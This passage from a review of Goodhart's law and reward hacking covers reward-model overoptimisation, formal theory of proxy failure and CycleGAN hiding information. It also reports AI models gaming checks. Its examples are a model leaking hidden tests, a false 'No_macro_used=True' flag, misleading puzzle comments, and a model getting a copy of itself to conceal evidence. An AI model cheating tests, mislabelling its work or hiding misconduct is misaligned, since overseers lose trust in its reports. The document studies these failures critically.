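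With p = 1, for example, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow at most 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

They tested the part about data in a larger version of Gao's experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, the researchers tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward. They then checked which function of M best described how these peaks grew. For the smallest proxy and error-free preferences, the functions explained the following shares of the variation.

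| Function of M | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

More data clearly brings diminishing returns, but √(log M) and log M fit the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) when the preferences had no errors. When random errors reversed about a third of the preferences, the fit was slightly worse, at around 95%, and log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

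The paper supports the early part of Gao's curve and replaces a fixed stopping point with one that depends on the data. But it explains only why the true reward stops rising. The limit levels off without falling, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a language model against their proxies. They say the next step is to test human preferences and actual training.

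The early peak in Bazzani and Mossing's historical-period scores looks like Gao's curve, but one model and a handful of evaluations aren't enough to establish that pattern. Some of their other scores were still rising, so the best stopping point probably depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Cheating on programming tasks

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs to complete a task. Its success is usually measured by automatic tests, and passing them is a proxy for working software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the limits of such tests in June when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

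METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work without stopping.

METR says a model is cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR doesn't give the rate in its post, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect it.

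The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a test of what a model does when someone gives it a task. This may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model's ability, because it gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the confidence interval is very wide.

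METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

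All three figures also depend on METR's ability to recognise cheating. Undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success, so the standard method can still give too high a result. Chu and colleagues could spot the problem with CycleGAN more easily because the dots on a roof reappeared from a blank grey area. But a program that passes its tests looks the same whether or not the model cheated, so an evaluator has to examine how the model produced it.

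### Labels that contradict the code

A model can also write something that misleads the system checking its work. Dharna describes how Pourcel and colleagues used one language model to generate programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. They wanted puzzles for as many combinations of skills as possible. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the generator started adding comments that said a puzzle needed advanced skills, although its code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labelling model included those skills in its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was.

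Pourcel and colleagues solved this by removing the comments before giving the code to the labelling model, so it had to base its labels on what the program did. A natural language autoencoder can't use this fix, because the reconstructor only has the text that the verbalizer writes.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, produced a similar false label during training. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning. Anthropic published the proof*, a newsletter article by akulakov about Anthropic's report on the model, describes a task whose instructions ruled out macros (short programs that automate a series of steps). The model used macros anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable, "No_macro_used=True", which nothing else in the script referred to.

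According to the article, the variable existed only to fool an automatic checker that might search the script for signs of compliance. This is plausible, since the variable did nothing in the program and what it stated was false. But the article doesn't show that any checker looked for such a variable, or that including it earned the model a higher reward. The model might instead have picked up a habit of labelling its scripts as compliant regardless of their contents.

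Part of the evidence for a motive comes from an activation verbalizer, which described the model's state at that moment as involving a "trick to obscure intent". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the audit of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken reasoning about grading in training transcripts, which makes the article's reading more likely. But they recommend relying on recurring themes and independent checks, and the verbalizer's description is a single phrase about a single script. A better test would be to give the model similar tasks with and without a mention of automatic checking and count how often the false label appears.

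### Why less visible cheating may not be progress

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR credited extensive monitoring and OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to cheat without writing that reasoning down.

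METR says it could become more worried if future models show far less of this behaviour, because training might have removed only the cheating that monitors can detect and not the tendency to cheat. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so METR has some reason to take the possibility seriously. Bashkirova and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with the road markings that their discriminator missed, but they could measure how much CycleGAN still relied on hidden signals. METR writes that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the question for a language model, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

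## What the cases share, and what formal accounts of Goodhart's law explain

In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scores higher than racing, while a mirrored street map scores the same as the correct one. People cite Goodhart's law for both, but Strathern's wording doesn't cover how a measure fails, or whether optimising it further is then harmful or merely useless. Several researchers have developed more precise versions, each based on assumptions that hold for only some of the cases.

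### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can measure only a metric M, and who accepts only states of the world where M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection pressure collapses the statistical relationship between G and M. The paper describes four variants, which often occur together.

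In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate usually isn't the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the extremes.

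In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the regulator fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of cases and left out terms that matter outside that range. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict wind damage as they usually do.

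Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes and the intervention changes the connection between the metric and the goal. A teacher who raises her students' marks without teaching them anything has raised the metric without advancing the goal. Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with reward models. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

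Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

### Ordinary noise and heavy-tailed noise

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to put into numbers. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, and a proxy scores each one as

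U = V + X

where V is the answer's true value and X is an independent error. Both follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of U is then √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in U, so on average each supplies half of the winning score, and the winner's true value is about 2.3.

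Someone who could see the true values would have picked an answer worth 3.24. Selecting by the proxy loses about 30% of that possible gain, but it does no harm, and more selection still helps. The highest-scoring of a million answers would have a true value of about 3.4. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Halving every score makes that correction here. It gives an unbiased estimate of each answer's true value but doesn't change which answer ranks first.

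The result depends on how often large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, with heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are much more common. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true value V plus an error X, and the score is 20. If V and X are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the most likely explanation is an even split of 10 and 10. The probability density of a pair of values is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2), which is e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the even split and e⁻²⁰⁰ for an average answer with an error of 20. In this case, a very high score is good evidence of a very good answer.

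Now suppose the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². An error above 20 then occurs once in 400 answers, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³, so nearly every answer that scores above 20 is an ordinary answer with a huge error. The average true value of these answers is about 0.1. For scores above 100 it is about 0.02, which is hardly better than picking at random.

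Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Raising the threshold t far enough removes the whole gain. If the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper bound, the average true value instead grows without limit as t rises.

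A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. With the same error as before, a model normally produces an error above 1,000 once in a million answers. Suppose training raises this to one answer in 100. Errors above 1,000 average 2,000, so the mean proxy score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because 99% of the answers haven't changed. If the model instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, the mean score again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. A model can therefore get a very high score with almost no KL penalty while the quality of its answers stays the same.

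Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. If a model gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every possible text, so rare extreme errors may still exist.

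Light tails make the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value weren't independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one unit of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet at high thresholds, mediocre answers with large errors crowd out the excellent ones, and the average true value stops growing. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it works out at 1.)

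*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring cases falls to zero and then becomes negative as the tail gets heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version that doesn't assume independence.

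### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might want a guarantee that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. A policy π is a system's rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are its average total rewards under two reward functions, such as the true reward and the proxy. The two functions are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

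J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may give the same score to two policies that differ in true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

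The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, while another always cleans the attic alone. The proxy gives the first policy 0.9 and the second 1, but their true values are 1.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

The main theorem shows that this is typical. Across all policies that may act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The simplest version of the argument starts with one policy that is best on both measures and another that is worst on both. A mixed policy follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π ties with one mixture on the true reward, at λ = α, and with one on the proxy, at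 λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one measure and lower on the other. An unhackable proxy therefore requires α = β for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

Restricting the system to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists.

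The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. A hackable proxy can therefore work well in practice, and the theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible policy.

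### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The cleaning robot's proxy leaves out a room, but nothing forces the robot to make that room dirty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the case where the omitted things compete with the rewarded ones. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, the proxy depends on fewer than L of them, and a shared limit keeps the system from raising every attribute at once.

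One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue A, the quality of engagement B, the diversity of content C and the wellbeing of the community D. The true utility is A + B + C + D, and limited attention requires

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The proxy is A + B, because C and D are hard to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts at A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, for a utility of 16. As the system raises A and B, it can pass through the point where all four equal 5, for a utility of 20. But the proxy is 10 there and can still grow. It reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are zero. The true utility is then also about 14.1, less than the 16 at the start.

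The loss is modest here because C and D stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result requires that utility always increases with each attribute, that every attribute counts toward the shared limit, and that no sequence of possible states keeps utility up while some attribute grows or shrinks without bound. As a remedy, they suggest that the designer update the proxy regularly as the world changes.

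A more recent theorem supports the same conclusion. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove that an agent optimising an evaluation with a limited number of dimensions must under-invest in the qualities that the evaluation omits.

### Proxies that work near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition on how designers choose proxies. A designer picks a measure that tracks the true reward for some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

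In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among many human drivers, and the true aim is to shorten journeys. Average speed is a good proxy as long as the cars drive normally. To maximise it, the automated cars block the slip roads, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast but leaves drivers trying to join it waiting indefinitely.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The definition depends only on whether the optimised policy ends up worse than the base policy, so disagreements between the proxy and the true reward don't count if optimisation never reaches them. The definition also excludes functions that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

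The definition leads to a guarantee. If g is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain takes the policy further away, to χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The formula applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy couldn't have done.

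Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this idea in five environments. In one, a system gave insulin to simulated people with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on patients' health. Maximising the proxy without a penalty gave −599.0, and the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. A χ² penalty on the situations reached, as well as the actions, gave −47.6. The penalty on actions failed because each dose was only slightly smaller, but the reductions added up to dangerous blood sugar levels. In a test with chatbots, where the two kinds of penalty coincide, χ² scored slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and the base policy scored 16.37.

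These figures use the best strength for each penalty, as judged by the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy can't choose the strength that way, though Laidlaw and colleagues also found that their penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

### How much a proxy has to specify

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is one of two recent results on proxies that contain only part of what the designer knows. It describes an agent that can earn a large reward M by reaching a goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Another state is useful only as a step towards the goal. The theorem shows that rewarding the agent even slightly for being in that state can keep it there permanently. Suppose M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal once every 1,000 steps, for an average reward of 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step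 in the useful state, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there. The reappearing targets in CoastRunners create the same incentive.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. But if the number is above zero and some uninformed policies are better than others, there is a limited level of capability at which maximising the proxy improves on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It gives a reason to limit optimisation even when nobody has found a fault in the proxy.

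### How many solutions the cycle loss admits

All these accounts assume that optimisation selects some outcomes over others. But by the re-encoding argument, CycleGAN can have many translators with exactly the same loss, one for every shuffle that preserves the overall distribution of images.

Moriakov and colleagues estimate how many solutions there could be for handwritten digits. If a network represents a digit's identity separately from its style, and each digit is equally common, then any reordering of the ten digits is a possible solution. That gives 10! = 3,628,800 solutions before counting changes of style.

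Training never reaches a loss of exactly zero, so they also prove a bound for imperfect translators. If φ is a smooth shuffle with a smooth inverse, L is the full loss including the identity loss, and a is the weight of the identity loss, then

L(shuffled) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(original) + 2a · E‖φ(x) − x‖

The constant C is the largest factor by which undoing the shuffle can increase the difference between two images. For a mirror flip, C is 1. Without an identity loss, a is 0, so if flipped images are exactly as common as the originals, flipping a nearly perfect translator gives another that is at least as close to perfect. With an identity loss, the bound allows some extra loss, which is small for shuffles that change images only a little.

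A designer can reduce the freedom by requiring the translation to preserve some summary of the input. Moriakov and colleagues discuss a system that preserves an image's style, such as coarse facial features. They expect this to rule out shuffles that change the style, but shuffles that preserve it would remain. The designer then has to know which features matter and build a summary that contains them.

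*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017), by Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, measures a translator's complexity by the number of layers needed to compute it. If the meaningful translation is simpler than its shuffled versions, a small network might find it without training that specifies which one is intended. This would help explain why CycleGAN often works even though many translations satisfy its training objective perfectly. But simplicity depends on the network's design, not the task, so it favours the intended translation only where the two happen to agree. CycleGAN permuted digits even though leaving an image unchanged is about the simplest translation possible, which shows that they don't always agree.

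### Which account fits CycleGAN

Noise in the measure can't explain the mirrored map. The reconstruction loss gives the correct map and the mirrored one the same score however many photographs the designer uses, so a more precise measurement wouldn't separate them. Regressional Goodhart also predicts that the selected map will be better than average, though worse than its score suggests, whereas a fully mirrored map puts nearly every turn on the wrong side.

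Extremal Goodhart fits the hidden signal better, since training leads the model to produce maps with a faint texture that no person would draw. It doesn't fit the mirrored map, which looks like an ordinary map of another neighbourhood, so keeping outputs close to typical maps wouldn't prevent mirroring.

Causal Goodhart is the closest match of the four variants. Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases where the metric has another cause that the regulator overlooked. CycleGAN's designers expected the reconstruction to depend on the visible streets, but the forging experiment shows that the faint signal affects it too. The repairs that add noise or remove fine detail work by preventing the signal from affecting the reconstruction.

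The breeders in the cobra story also found a second way to produce what the authorities were counting. But they understood the scheme and wanted the money, whereas CycleGAN's networks need no goals of their own. When Chu and colleagues describe training as an adversarial attack, they mean that gradients find small changes with large effects. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. CycleGAN's much smaller networks get a similar result without any strategy, because the network under attack is being trained to cooperate.

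None of the four variants covers that cooperation. In the simple models of Manheim and Garrabrant, and in the theorems on tails, hackability and omitted attributes, the proxy is a fixed function. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designer change it, but towards what the designer wants.) In a reconstruction check, training changes the proxy to suit the generator. If the reconstructor is always the best possible one, the generator F gets the score

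S(F) = min over G of E‖G(F(x)) − x‖

When the reconstructor can adapt to the generator, the reconstruction score measures only whether the photograph can be recovered from the output. Any invertible change to the output leaves the score the same, because the best reconstructor changes to match. If the reconstructor is instead frozen as G₀, the score for generator F on photographs x is E‖G₀(F(x)) − x‖, and a mirrored map scores badly. Freezing stops the generator from choosing its own code, but it brings back ordinary Goodhart effects, because the generator can now exploit G₀'s mistakes.

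*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents it evaluates. This fits cases where the evaluator is a frozen image model or a game's scoring rules, but it fits CycleGAN less well, because the reconstructor's faults depend on the generator it trained with.

Formal definitions of hacking also give odd results for CycleGAN. If training could choose only between the correct map and the mirrored one, the proxy would be unhackable under Skalse's definition because it scores both the same, even though it gives training no reason to choose the correct one. Adding a mostly correct map that blurs a few streets together would make the proxy hackable, because a perfect mirrored map reconstructs better than the blurred one despite being a worse translation.

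Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking requires a base policy, which CycleGAN lacks because it starts from random parameters. The nearest equivalent is CycleGAN trained without the cycle-consistency loss. Adding that loss more than doubled the share of correct pixels, so by this standard no reward hacking took place, even though the networks hid information. Lee's translation networks did reward hack by the same standard, because joint training cut their English score by more than half.

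For natural language autoencoders, the warm-started verbalizer can serve as the base for comparison, and whether reinforcement learning produced hacking depends on the intended property. In the MATS team's small model, the share of accurate claims fell during reinforcement learning, which would count as hacking if the aim was a list of true statements. But in similar models, the descriptions became better at distinguishing one text from another, so the proxy worked if that was the aim.

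### Where the intended property falls and where it goes unenforced

The omitted-attributes model helps explain why optimisation damages the intended property in some cases and merely fails to secure it in others. A CycleGAN map can show accurate streets while carrying a faint signal, because the signal takes up only a few brightness steps and hardly competes with the streets. The boat, by contrast, can't race while it circles in the lagoon. Text also leaves less room to do both. Lee's networks had to fit their messages into the length of the French source, so a word chosen to help the second network replaced one an English reader needed. Bazzani and Mossing's 150-token descriptions may have lost remarks about historical periods in the same way.

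Competition doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, since a chatbot's answer can in principle score highly with the reward model and also be good. A better explanation is that the proxy's errors aren't independent of the quality of the answers.

The repairs differ in whether they add outside information. Noise and filters block an unwanted route, which reduces hiding but gives the generator no information about the right answer. This may be why they sharply reduced hiding in CycleGAN's street maps but improved accuracy only a little. Other repairs bring in information from outside the pair of networks, such as the image constraint in Lee's experiment, new human comparisons for reward models, and a few matched images for translators with equal loss. This information can separate outcomes that the original proxy scored equally, or correct the proxy where it scored the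 wrong outcome higher.

The table compares the main cases. The checker is whatever produces the score, such as a reconstructor, a reward model or a set of tests.

| Case | Proxy | Intended property | Checker trained with the generator? | What training exploits | Effect on the intended property | Repair that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN street maps | Cycle-consistency loss and discriminators | Correct map | Yes | Faint signals and swapped labels | Unenforced, though better than without the cycle loss | Noise or a guess discriminator reduced hiding; accuracy rose slightly |
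| CycleGAN microscope images | Same | Image shows every nucleus in the mask | Yes | A hidden copy of the mask | Unenforced; nuclei go missing | Frequency filter, with reconstructed masks as labels |
| Symbol game with 64 objects | Correct report of two attributes | Symbols with stable meanings | Yes | A codebook for whole objects | Unenforced | Fewer symbols and no memory between rounds |
| French to German through English | Probability of the correct German | Correct English | Yes | Private word meanings and repetition | Falls | Language model and image constraint |
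| CycleCap captions | Similarity of the redrawn picture | Accurate, complete caption | No, frozen | Blind spots in the similarity measure | Rises with DreamSim, falls with LPIPS | A better similarity measure |
| Natural language autoencoders | Reconstructed activation | True, useful description | Yes | False but related claims, and copied text | Mixed; descriptions become more informative, but small models make fewer true claims | Warm start and KL penalty for readability; brief training with a judge for accuracy |
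| CoastRunners | Game score | Finishing the race | No, fixed rules | Targets that reappear | Falls | None tested |
| Robot hand | Human choices from one camera | Grasping the object | Partly; it learns from new human choices | Missing depth in the picture | Unenforced; the hand only appears to grasp | Lines that make depth visible |
| Chatbot reward models | Reward model's score | Gold model's score | No, frozen | Errors in the reward model | Rises, then falls | Larger reward models and more comparisons |
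| Coding agents | Automatic tests | Working software | No, fixed tests | Leaked tests and answers | Unenforced | None shown; counting cheating as failure corrects only the measurement |
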